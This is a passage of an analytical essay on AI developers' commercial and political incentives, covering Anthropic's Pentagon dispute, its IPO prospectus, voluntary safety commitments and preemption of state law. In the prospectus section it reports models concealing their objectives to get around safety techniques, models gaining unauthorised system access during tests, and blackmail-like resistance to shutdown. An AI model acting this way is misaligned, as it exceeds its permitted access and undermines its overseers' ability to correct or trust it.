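The Pentagon, an Anthropic customer, in effect accused the company of performative safety. Hegseth called Anthropic's stance "corporate virtue-signaling", and the Pentagon accused the company in a memorandum of using the negotiations for its own public relations.

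The history of the negotiations counts against the idea that Anthropic refused mainly for publicity. Both limits were in its terms before the dispute. Amodei spent weeks privately exchanging draft contract language with the Pentagon, gave up most of the other restrictions and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. But Anthropic could have refused on principle and still expected the publicity to help.

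The $200 million agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, no more than a tenth of what Anthropic's thousand largest business customers were spending by August. But Anthropic told Lin's court that the threatened penalties, if imposed in full, would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related customers by 50–100%, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars".

A company asking a court for protection has a reason to give a high estimate of its losses. Lin also suspended the broadest measures after four weeks, so the actual loss was probably much smaller than the forecast. But Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that the designation has already cost it billions in business.

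The recorded losses are smaller. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it, and that its stock market prospectus warns that some may delay purchases. It is unclear whether the Pentagon cancelled its existing contracts. Clearinghouse says it did, but the government argued in San Francisco that it had not yet terminated Anthropic's federal contracts.

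The evidence that Anthropic gained business is weaker still. Government lawyers pointed out that its revenue and valuation had risen since the designation. Lin gave this little weight because her injunction was protecting the company at the time. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI in the Ramp data began in April, soon after the dispute, but the timing alone proves little. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, which suggests the refusal impressed some of the people Anthropic would like to hire. No figure shows how many customers or recruits Anthropic won as a result.

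A company that expects a refusal to cost it $600 million and earn it $400 million in goodwill will refuse only if keeping the limits is worth at least $200 million to it for other reasons. If it expects $700 million in goodwill, it will refuse even if it cares nothing about autonomous weapons. Anthropic's refusal should therefore be judged by what the company expected on 26 February, when it knew about Hegseth's threats but not how judges and customers would react. Even if the refusal later proved profitable, it could have been a risk at the time.

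If refusing had looked like an easy way to make money, one of Anthropic's competitors would probably have tried it. But goodwill may be worth more to Anthropic than to its competitors because it sells itself on safety, and the first company to refuse gets most of the attention. On balance, the refusal looks like a costly signal, though probably a less costly one than Anthropic's court filings suggest.

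The refusal is also a narrow signal. It showed that Anthropic would risk a lot of money to keep two limits on how the military uses its models. It is weaker evidence of whether the company would fall behind its competitors for the sake of safety, which was Zarkesh's worry. The refusal may not have reduced the risk much either, if the Pentagon can get what it wants from another supplier.

### When a buyer punishes restraint

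The Pentagon had a reasonable concern. A military that relies on a model needs to know it will work during an operation, and the supplier's idea of acceptable use may differ from that of elected officials. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in the D.C. Circuit, argues that a company can decline the government's business but shouldn't become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations."

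The government could have met this concern by buying from another company, and Anthropic had offered to help it switch. Instead, it tried to cut Anthropic off from every federal agency and from the private business of government contractors. Lin has blocked those wider measures, but the Pentagon's own exclusion of Anthropic still stands.

Other suppliers could draw different lessons from the two rulings. Lin concluded that Anthropic was punished more for its public criticism than for its position on the contract. On that view, a developer that wants to keep a limit should negotiate quietly. But recruits and other customers can't credit a company for a refusal they never hear about, so negotiating quietly removes much of the commercial reward for restraint.

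Under the D.C. Circuit's reading, a company may be at risk even if it refuses quietly. Bot Mutiny reports that Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, warned that whoever replaces Anthropic will have to accept Hegseth's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat". The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, similarly complains in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors less certain of what counts as a supply chain risk.

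The penalty makes a refusal more convincing, because a company that only wanted good publicity would now be less likely to refuse. It also makes refusals rarer, since a developer willing to give up a $200 million contract to keep a limit may not be willing to give up several billion.

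## Investors, stock listings and warnings of danger

A company that turns down several billion dollars to keep a promise is giving up its shareholders' money. Investors therefore need to know what a company means when it calls itself careful. It may mean that it expects fewer accidents, lawsuits and bans, all of which cost shareholders money, or that it will sometimes give up profit to protect people who own no shares.

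Suppose a developer has a 4% chance each year of an accident that would cost it $50 billion. If monitoring costs $500 million a year and halves that chance, it reduces expected accident losses by $1 billion a year, so shareholders should want it. But delaying a launch by three months might cost $3 billion in sales and mostly prevent harm to people outside the company. Investors who care only about returns will pay less for shares in a company they expect to delay.

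Any sensible company would buy the monitoring, so a recruit looking for a careful employer learns more from the delay. A company therefore gains by telling investors that safety protects its revenue and telling recruits that it puts safety first. Both claims can be true because they describe different decisions. But recruits can read stock market filings and investors can read blog posts, so a company can more easily change what it emphasizes to each group than the facts it gives them.

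### Anthropic's purpose and who controls it

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic filed a Form S-1 with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets. An S-1 contains a prospectus, which describes a company to people who might buy its shares.

Anthropic describes itself as a public benefit corporation on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The directors of such a company must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of the people it affects and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

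Public benefit corporation status matters most when somebody makes a tempting offer to buy the company. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes the law professor Stavros Gadinis on Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. Gadinis said Musk offered so much that Twitter's directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing, even if they thought he was the wrong owner. If Twitter had been a public benefit corporation, they could have considered more than the price.

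Public benefit corporation status permits sacrifices but does little to compel them. Delaware law doesn't fix how much weight the public should get, and only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over the balance. Someone who is harmed by the company's AI but owns no shares can't sue on this ground. The company must report periodically on how it has served the people it affects. Chakravorti (2026) complains in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that Anthropic's disclosures describe effort and not results. OpenAI is a public benefit corporation too, so the status can't help an investor or a recruit choose between the two companies.

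Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have no financial stake in the company. According to the cover, the Trust generally elects and removes the directors who will make up a majority of the board. But Ortutay reports that the Trust elects only three of the seven directors by itself. Shareholders elect another three, and the co-founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes. The Trust helps nominate the seventh, but a board committee has to consent, and the founders will probably control that committee.

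Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely and can overrule the Trust if employees side with them. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* had earlier complained that Anthropic had never shown the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* said that the Trust could make sure the company's leaders had reasons to evaluate models for catastrophic risks and did not put being first to market above all else.

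The arrangement restrains outside investors much more than it restrains the founders. A fund that wanted faster launches couldn't vote the founders out, so the founders are free to delay a model at shareholders' expense, and equally free to rush one. The structure therefore protects safety only as long as the founders want it to, and they can change their minds or leave.

It also gives no protection against creditors. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts Anthropic's computing commitments at $750 billion. Some agreements require minimum payments regardless of demand, and missing certain obligations could trigger defaults on others. A long pause would be very expensive for a company with these commitments, whoever elects its board.

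### What the prospectus lists as risks

A prospectus must describe the main risks to investors' money. Anthropic's risk section is about 69,800 words, by Mills's count, compared with 15,600 for Meta's. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counts 93 pages, compared with 38 for the rocket and AI company SpaceX.

Anthropic warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also warns that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that it may become less able to measure their alignment as a result. Nolan adds that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophe. Some of the risks have already become real. Mills reports that four Anthropic models gained unauthorised access to other organisations'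 systems during security tests. One used a password it had discovered to become an administrator, changed settings and accessed somebody's personal information.

Anthropic presents some of its safety positions as risks to the business. Its prospectus warns investors that the company's dispute with the Pentagon could do "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends. The prospectus also discusses keeping customers' data to detect misuse. Mowshowitz mentions this practice among the reasons for a weak third quarter, when revenue still grew 45% in three months.

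Anthropic also tells investors that its success depends on having the best models, and that those models' abilities may advance faster than the company can develop and check safety measures.

The list of risks also includes losing key staff. If researchers join Anthropic because it gives up profit, and Anthropic needs them to make money, then it recovers some of the profit it gives up. Even an investor with no interest in humanity's future might therefore approve of giving up some profit.

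Chakravorti objects that harms appear in the prospectus only as possible costs to Anthropic. He found that it mentions over-reliance on AI once and never mentions the erosion of workers' skills. This is largely because a prospectus exists to protect people who buy shares.

### How the essays differ

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published six weeks before the filing, Amodei (2026) called for AI developers to slow the improvement of their models' capabilities and wrote that Anthropic had tried to put "prudence over profit". As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, it instead emphasizes a core business plan of "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. Anthropic will admit embedded evaluators even if its rivals do not, but the rest of Amodei's plan has to apply to the whole industry.

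These positions are compatible, because a company can want limits on the pace of AI development and still keep up with its competitors until those limits exist. But someone who read only the essay would expect a very different year at Anthropic from someone who read only the business plan.

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic is playing down both the danger and its own willingness to "pay real costs for safety" because it wants to sound like a normal company. The wording of the main warning, quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), supports him. Anthropic writes that people inside and outside the company have raised concerns that advanced AI could pose existential risks if developers don't take proper precautions. Nolan notes that Amodei himself has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%.

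Mills calls the same section the wildest set of risk factors in the history of stock listings. The two readings conflict less than they seem to, because Mills compared the prospectus with other companies' prospectuses, while Mowshowitz compared it with Anthropic's statements elsewhere. The milder tone would make sense if investors dislike hearing about sacrifice, but lawyers would also favor it because they wouldn't want to defend a figure like 10% in court.

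Comparable documents are scarce. OpenAI submitted its own S-1 confidentially in June 2026 (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*), so the public couldn't read it. Microsoft, which is much older and sells many other products, listed much more ordinary worries in its annual report for 2023, warning that flawed algorithms or biased data could harm people and lead to legal liability.

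The warnings did not stop people from buying Anthropic's shares. The company raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The offer price was $83 (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026). The shares closed at just over $97 on the first day, even though US share indexes had hit seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). That made the company worth $1.3 trillion (Bhuiyan, *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, 2026). The price doesn't show what investors thought of the warnings, since Anthropic had been making similar ones for years.

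### Why a prospectus is not a blog post

Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares can sue if the registration statement misstates a material fact, meaning one a reasonable investor would consider important, or omits one needed to keep it from being misleading. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive. An investor who sues over a blog post usually has to show that the company misled investors knowingly or recklessly. A recruit who took a job because of the same post will usually have no claim under securities law.

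Companies say noticeably less when these rules apply. Anthropic (2026) announced its first filing, a confidential one, in June. The announcement was a few sentences long and gave neither a price nor the number of shares.

Courts call vague optimism "puffery" and don't treat it as a promise, because they assume that no sensible investor relies on it. In 1995 Congress also protected forecasts that come with meaningful warnings. That protection excludes initial public offerings, but a similar rule developed by courts can cover them. The first statement in this table is from the founders' letter in Anthropic's prospectus, and the others are invented.

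| Statement | Likely treatment if it turns out to be wrong |
|---|---|
| "Anthropic is a deeply values-driven organization" | Too vague to sue over |
| "We expect our safeguards to keep pace with our models" | A forecast, which specific warnings can protect |
| "We believe our safeguards are adequate" | An opinion, misleading if the company didn't hold it or hid facts that undermined it |
| "We tested this model for biological risks before release" | A factual claim, which can make the company liable if it is false and material |

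These rules encourage companies to list every danger they can while making only vague claims about their virtues. Companies therefore publish long lists of risks partly to protect themselves from liability, so a list's length is little evidence of how careful a company is.

The most informative entries describe things that have already happened. A company can mislead investors by describing a risk as hypothetical after it has materialised. In 2021 a US appeals court let investors sue Alphabet, Google's parent company, for telling them its risks hadn't materially changed when it had already found a software flaw that exposed users' data. Alphabet later agreed to pay $350 million to settle. Anthropic would have run a similar risk if it had warned that its models might someday break into other organisations' systems without disclosing that four of them already had.

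### The first cases on exaggerated AI claims

The SEC has punished companies for exaggerating their use of AI, often called "AI-washing". It announced its first two cases in March 2024, against the investment advisers Delphia and Global Predictions. Delphia had claimed that it used AI to make investment predictions from its clients' data, but it had never built this ability. Global Predictions had falsely called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". The two firms paid a total of $400,000 without admitting or denying the findings.

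In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto Automation, which sold AI to take orders at drive-through restaurants, had misled investors by claiming that its product eliminated human order-taking. Most orders needed human help. That April the SEC accused the founder of Nate, a shopping app, of raising more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases when contract workers were doing it by hand.

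All four cases were about what a company's AI could do or whether the company used AI at all. None was about safety. An investigator can much more easily find out who typed in a customer's order than judge whether a developer's safeguards are good enough.

Some safety claims are just as easy to check. If a developer falsely told investors that it had tested a model for biological risks, its internal records would probably show this. The SEC would still have to prove that the claim was material, which is harder if investors mostly care about revenue. The cases are therefore a usable precedent for false statements about safety work, but they help very little when a developer truthfully describes work that achieves nothing.

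### Whether warnings of danger are advertising

A company that says its product might destroy the world also implies that the product is extraordinarily powerful. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* notes that many of the industry's most vocal critics consider such warnings self-serving because they make AI companies seem more valuable. Quartz called Amodei's January 2026 essay of warnings partly "a positioning statement". Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that when Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Anthropic was preparing to list its shares and boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion.

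That timing is suggestive, but a sincere chief executive might also speak when the most people are listening. A rise in a company's share price after its warnings, controlling for other news, would be better evidence. Researchers can now look for this at Anthropic because its shares trade every day. Internal messages that discussed warnings as a way to attract customers would be stronger evidence still.

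Warning that a model can find security flaws nobody else has found advertises its abilities, but warning that it conceals its objectives does not help sell it, because customers would have to live with that behaviour. In the prospectus, Anthropic discloses that its own models have shown behaviour resembling blackmail, including attempts to resist being shut down, and calls its safeguards "incomplete". Lawyers might insist on these admissions, but a marketing department would be unlikely to choose them.

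Mowshowitz found that Anthropic used its prospectus to advertise the power of AI by promising faster science, economic growth and cures for major diseases, not by appealing to fear. A prospectus would be a good place to use fear if it sold shares, so this counts against the simplest version of the argument, in which danger itself attracts investors. It doesn't rule out that years of public warnings had already helped convince investors that the technology was powerful.

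Warnings also create problems for the company. They encourage lawmakers to regulate it, and Anthropic tells investors that its statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". They can also make political enemies. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to win favourable regulation. 404 Media thought Amodei's conciliatory reply was meant to calm investors.

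It is hard to say which effect is larger. For a company worth $1.3 trillion, a warning that raised its valuation by 1% would add $13 billion. If the same warning added one percentage point to the chance of a law that halved the company's value, the expected loss would be $6.5 billion. Nobody has measured either effect, and small changes to these assumed figures would reverse the result.

The fear of AI is also older than the AI companies. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that machines might pursue purposes their makers hadn't intended, when nobody had such a machine to sell. Amodei was working on AI's risks by 2016, years before he co-founded Anthropic. This history is good evidence that AI companies didn't invent the danger to promote themselves, but weaker evidence that they don't exploit it now, since a person can hold a belief for years before it becomes profitable.

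## Voluntary commitments as a way to forestall or weaken law

A developer that persuades lawmakers it is already careful may face a weaker law, or none. This is one of the largest rewards for a good reputation, because a strict law could delay every model the company makes. Companies can seek it by restraining themselves before lawmakers act, or by supporting a mild national law that replaces stricter state ones.

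### How much an industry has to volunteer

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) argues that an industry can head off a campaign for a law by voluntarily making some of the improvements the law would bring. Campaigners have to organise, hire experts and hold politicians' attention while the industry lobbies against them. They will do this only if the law would improve things enough to justify the money and effort. Once the industry has made some of the improvements itself, the remaining gain may be too small to be worth a campaign.

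Suppose a law would require AI developers to adopt ten safety measures, each worth $10 million to the public and costing the industry $8 million. A campaign for the law would certainly succeed, but it would cost the public $40 million, and the industry would spend $20 million opposing it.

| Measures the industry volunteers | What a law would add | Is the campaign worth it? | Public's gain after campaign costs | Industry's total cost |
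|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | Yes | $60 million | $100 million |
| 3 | $70 million | Yes | $60 million | $100 million |
| 6 | $40 million | No, it only breaks even | $60 million | $48 million |
| 8 | $20 million | No | $80 million | $64 million |

The industry does best by volunteering six measures, which saves it $52 million compared with doing nothing and leaves the public no worse off than if the public had fought for the law and won. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett set out conditions under which self-regulation leaves everyone at least as well off in this way. They also found that US companies cut their toxic releases when the threat of regulation grew, as measured by membership in conservation groups, so the threat of a law can do some good even if the law never passes.

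The public can also lose from the bargain, most obviously when nobody can check whether the industry has kept it. If the industry claims to have adopted six measures but has adopted only two, the campaigners still do not campaign, and the public gets $20 million instead of $60 million.

Companies may also drop a voluntary measure once the threat has passed. If each measure's benefits arrive evenly over ten years and the companies abandon all six after five, the public will have gained $30 million. A new campaign would cost another $40 million and bring $50 million in benefits over the remaining years, leaving the public with a net gain of $40 million.

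A third problem is that campaigners may care about only some of the people at risk. If they count half of the benefit, each measure is worth $5 million to them, and the industry can stop them by voluntarily adopting two measures. The public then gets $20 million, when the full law would have left it with $60 million. Campaigners seem likely to undercount the benefit in this way for catastrophic AI risks, since many of the people in danger live in other countries or have never heard of the bill.

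Bargaining over self-regulation takes time even when companies do it honestly. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, a later paper that models activists, companies and regulators, finds that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but causes delays. A two-year delay matters more for AI than for most industries because AI systems may be far more capable by the end of it.

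Some evidence suggests that voluntary programmes weaken the demand for law. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) reports experiments on how voters, activists and government officials responded to companies' voluntary environmental programmes. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part, which gives an industry a reason to keep commitments undemanding enough for everyone to sign. People may be harder to reassure about AI than about the environment.

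### Responsible Care

In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, a trade body, launched Responsible Care, one of the best-known voluntary programmes. Five years earlier, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. The share of Americans who viewed the chemical industry favourably fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% by 1990, and most people did not distinguish between one chemical company and another. The trade magazine Chemical Processing mentions the argument that the programme began as a defence against "an avalanche of regulation".

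Every member of the association had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to keep reducing waste but didn't specify by how much, so a company could comply by using less office paper. Companies assessed their own progress, and no outsider had to verify it. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

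King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They used the toxic release reports that US law requires from factories, covering 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, estimated how much a facility of a given size and type normally released, and scored each company by how far its facilities were above or below that level.

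Companies that polluted heavily for their sector were more likely to belong to Responsible Care, much as untrustworthy websites were more likely to carry TRUSTe's seal. Large and well-known companies were also more likely to belong, probably because they had more to lose from the industry's bad reputation.

Once in the programme, members improved more slowly than non-members. This difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, so the safer conclusion is that membership didn't make companies improve faster, not that it made them worse. Members may also have reported their releases more fully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start than they were.

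The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted releases by nearly half over the period, and it improved faster after 1990 than before. But the members' rate of improvement did not increase, so the acceleration came from non-members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned outside attention towards companies that hadn't joined. That shift would have benefited any company that joined to escape attention.

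The US nuclear power industry seems to have regulated itself more successfully through its Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The industry had fewer companies and less competition, and a government regulator backed the institute. The institute twice passed its own findings to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and one case ended in a shutdown order. King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation may need penalties imposed by informed outsiders.

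Responsible Care later became stricter. In Duke Chronicle (2002), the industry responded to the research by saying it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a mandatory, externally verified security programme.

### The White House commitments

King and Lenox could measure what companies did because the law required factories to report it, but researchers who study AI companies' promises have to rely mainly on what the companies choose to publish.

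In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised to test their models before release, with outside help, and to protect unreleased model weights. They also promised to share information about risks, reward outsiders who found flaws, label AI-generated audio and images, and publish their models' abilities and limits. Finally, they promised to research AI's risks to society and to use AI against problems such as climate change. The companies said they intended to keep these commitments until regulation covered the same issues. They faced no penalty for breaking them, and nobody was assigned to check compliance.

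Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and scored all 16 companies on evidence published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each company separately and agreed 76% of the time, and the whole team resolved their disagreements. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%, while Apple scored lowest at 13%.

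Companies did worst on protecting model weights. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and the average was 17%. (The results section gives 22.9%, but only the abstract's 17% fits the individual scores.) The next weakest area was rewarding outsiders who report flaws, at 34%. This is more surprising, because a reward scheme works better when people know about it.

A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence. A company might guard its model weights well and not disclose how, because the details could help thieves. Except in the commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish proof.

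The scores can also be too generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, many of them because they made no models that produced any. Every company got credit for describing what its models could do, which companies would do anyway to sell them. But only Google and Inflection got credit for empowering their trust and safety teams, because the researchers required evidence that a team had resources or authority.

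A company could get a perfect score without the commitments having changed its behaviour. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group scored higher because its business practices already fitted the commitments better. They recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, explaining what they did and whether they would have done it anyway.

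### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds for intolerable risk, and the company would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them.

These promises were easier to check, because anyone can see whether a company has published a document by a certain date. In December 2025, ten months after the deadline, METR found twelve companies with frameworks, all of them signatories. Only eight of the twelve said when they would halt development, so fewer than half of the signatories had published the most demanding part of what they promised.

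Some of the missing companies don't train frontier models, so their frameworks would have mattered less. Some companies probably wrote a framework sooner because of the commitments. But each company could choose its own thresholds, as chemical companies chose their own targets for waste, and nothing stopped it from weakening them later.

### Replacing state laws with a national one

Voluntary commitments haven't kept California, New York and Illinois from passing laws on frontier AI. An industry that can't satisfy every state can instead ask the federal government to override state laws.

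The earlier example shows how much the industry could gain if Congress barred states from acting. Suppose it costs campaigners $40 million to win a law in Congress, but only $10 million to win the same law in one large state. The state law would do almost as much good, because developers rarely build a separate model for a single state. The industry would have to volunteer nine measures to deter the state campaign, but only six if Congress barred state laws. The ban would save the industry $24 million and cost the public $30 million. A national law with strong requirements could easily make up for that loss, so the overall effect on the public depends on what Congress would put in place of the state laws.

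In March 2025, OpenAI asked the Trump administration to exempt developers from state AI laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. Google also called for national rules to override state ones. Both companies cited competition with China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes OpenAI's warning of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030".

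In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI as part of a budget bill. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to keep it. Anthropic's Dario Amodei opposed the ban in the New York Times, though he added that a national transparency standard could later replace state laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

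DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025) reports that a draft executive order leaked on 20 November, that the White House apparently paused it, and that Congress again failed to pass a moratorium that autumn. President Trump signed the order on 11 December. The technology industry had lobbied for such limits on the states, according to TheWrap's *Trump Signs AI Executive Order to Preempt State-Level Protections* (2025).

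The order pressures states to drop burdensome laws. It sets up a process for identifying these laws, challenging them in court and restricting federal funding for states that keep them, according to the law firm Baker Botts. The stated aim is a "minimally burdensome" national framework. The exceptions include child safety and states' own purchases of AI, according to another firm, Moore & Van Allen.

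In 2026, proposals in Congress began to offer more in return for limiting state law. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed the Great American AI Act in June. It would freeze state laws on AI development for three years and require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

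A draft Senate bill from September would override state AI laws, but it would also give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

In sixteen months, proposals to override state laws went from offering the public almost nothing in return to offering a power that no state has. This suggests that the industry can't get a light national rule simply by asking for one. We can also no longer infer much about a company's views from its support for "federal preemption", since the phrase covers both the 2025 ban and the September draft.

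### Money in the 2026 elections

Companies and their leaders also tried to influence who would write the law. In August 2025, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed Leading the Future, a new network of super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections. According to Fortune (2025), the network planned to spend $100 million on AI-friendly candidates from both parties and to oppose politicians it saw as holding the industry back. Brockman's donations are his own, so they are weaker evidence of OpenAI's policy than company donations would be. *The 2026 Midterms Could Decide AI's Future* (Urwin, 2025) reports that Meta also funded super PACs.

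Groups that wanted more regulation also received money from the industry. In February 2026, Anthropic announced that it was giving $20 million to one of them, Public First Action.

Fortune (2026), using figures from the news site Transformer, reported that the pro-regulation groups had spent nearly $28 million by late June, against $22 million for groups such as Leading the Future. But Leading the Future had raised over $100 million, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), and Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported in July that it still had plenty left.

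By then, neither side had gained much from its spending. Fortune counted 35 elections and concluded that AI companies were "getting very little in return". In July, Axios found that the AI issue alone was not clearly deciding races, so the candidates who had won with a group's support might have won without it.

Political spending is easier to check than most statements about safety, because super PACs have to report it to the Federal Election Commission. It shows what kind of law a donor wants, but it is much weaker evidence of how carefully the donor's company tests its models.

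### What companies ask lawmakers for

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked a Senate subcommittee for a new agency to license the most powerful models. The same month he said OpenAI might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the AI Act, but he withdrew the threat within days.

California's Senate Bill 1047, from 2024, was a clearer test. It would have made developers of the largest models write and follow safety plans, and let the state's attorney general sue those that did not. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, although all three had made the White House and Seoul commitments. OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic asked for changes, including limits on the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. After legislators made many of these changes, Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its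 costs. The governor vetoed the bill.

A company can care about safety and still oppose a badly written safety bill, so opposition to one bill proves little. Its response to a bill that avoids its objection is more revealing. A developer that opposed SB 1047 on the grounds that rules should be national should welcome a national bill of similar strength. If it opposes that bill too, its stated objection to SB 1047 was probably not its real reason.

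By this test, OpenAI's March 2025 request looks bad. It wanted the federal government to displace state laws but proposed a voluntary national arrangement, not the licensing agency Altman had described two years earlier. The September 2026 draft is much closer to his original request, so OpenAI's lobbying on it would be better evidence of what the company wants. Anthropic did better on the 2025 ban, which it opposed while asking for a national standard. But that standard was about transparency, and a company that already publishes a lot could easily meet it.

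### The case for national rules and voluntary trials

Companies' main argument for national rules is the cost of complying with fifty sets of state rules. If every state required its own annual safety report, at $200,000 each, the total would be $10 million a year, which could ruin a start-up but would make little difference to OpenAI. Conflicting rules would be a more serious problem for large developers. If one state required them to keep users' conversations for investigators and another required them to delete those conversations, they could not comply with both using one product.

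This is a good argument for having a national law, but it is not a reason to make that law strict or lenient. It is also weaker for laws on catastrophic risk than for those on other AI issues. Only a few states have passed laws on frontier models, and those laws are similar, so most of the conflict between them is still hypothetical.

The argument from competition with China is harder to assess. Abiri replies that a lead gained by dropping safety rules would not last, because the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. But even a short lead might be valuable if AI is improving quickly, and Chinese developers could catch up faster if only American ones had to slow down.

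The best argument for voluntary commitments is that they let companies find out what works before lawmakers require it. Wang and colleagues, who are otherwise critical, accept that companies can use them to try different approaches and to pursue goals other than avoiding lawsuits. If a legislature had written detailed rules for model testing in 2023, it would probably have required tests that were useless by 2025.

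The clearest example is safety frameworks, which companies adopted voluntarily for about two years before California made them compulsory in SB 53. Self-regulation didn't prevent a law, but it may have made the law milder, since developers still write their own frameworks. Whether the public lost anything depends on what California would have passed instead. A year earlier, its legislature had passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed. This suggests that the realistic alternative to a mild law was no law, although several of the companies that had made safety commitments had lobbied for that veto.

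## Support for regulation as a way to raise rivals' costs

A company can profit from a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its competitors more. A developer that asks lawmakers for strict rules may therefore be acting in its own interest, even though it looks sincere because companies usually lobby against rules that cost them money.

### When a costly rule pays

In *Raising Rivals' Costs*, the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman (1983) considered a large company that competes with many small ones. When something raises the small companies' costs, they charge more or sell less, and the large company can then charge more too. It gains if the market price rises by more than its own average cost. If it still sells the same quantity, Q, its profit changes by

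Q × (rise in price − rise in average cost)

Suppose a developer sells a billion units of AI work a year at $10 each. A safety rule adds 10 cents to its average cost per unit and $1.50 to that of its small competitors, and the market price rises by 40 cents. The developer makes $300 million more a year, at its customers' expense. If the price rose by only 5 cents, it would make $50 million less.

Raising rivals' costs is cheaper than a price war, because the company doesn't have to lose money first, and it gains even if its rivals survive. In an early example from American coal mining, large, mechanised mines were accused of agreeing to high wages across the industry because smaller mines, which used more labour, couldn't afford them.

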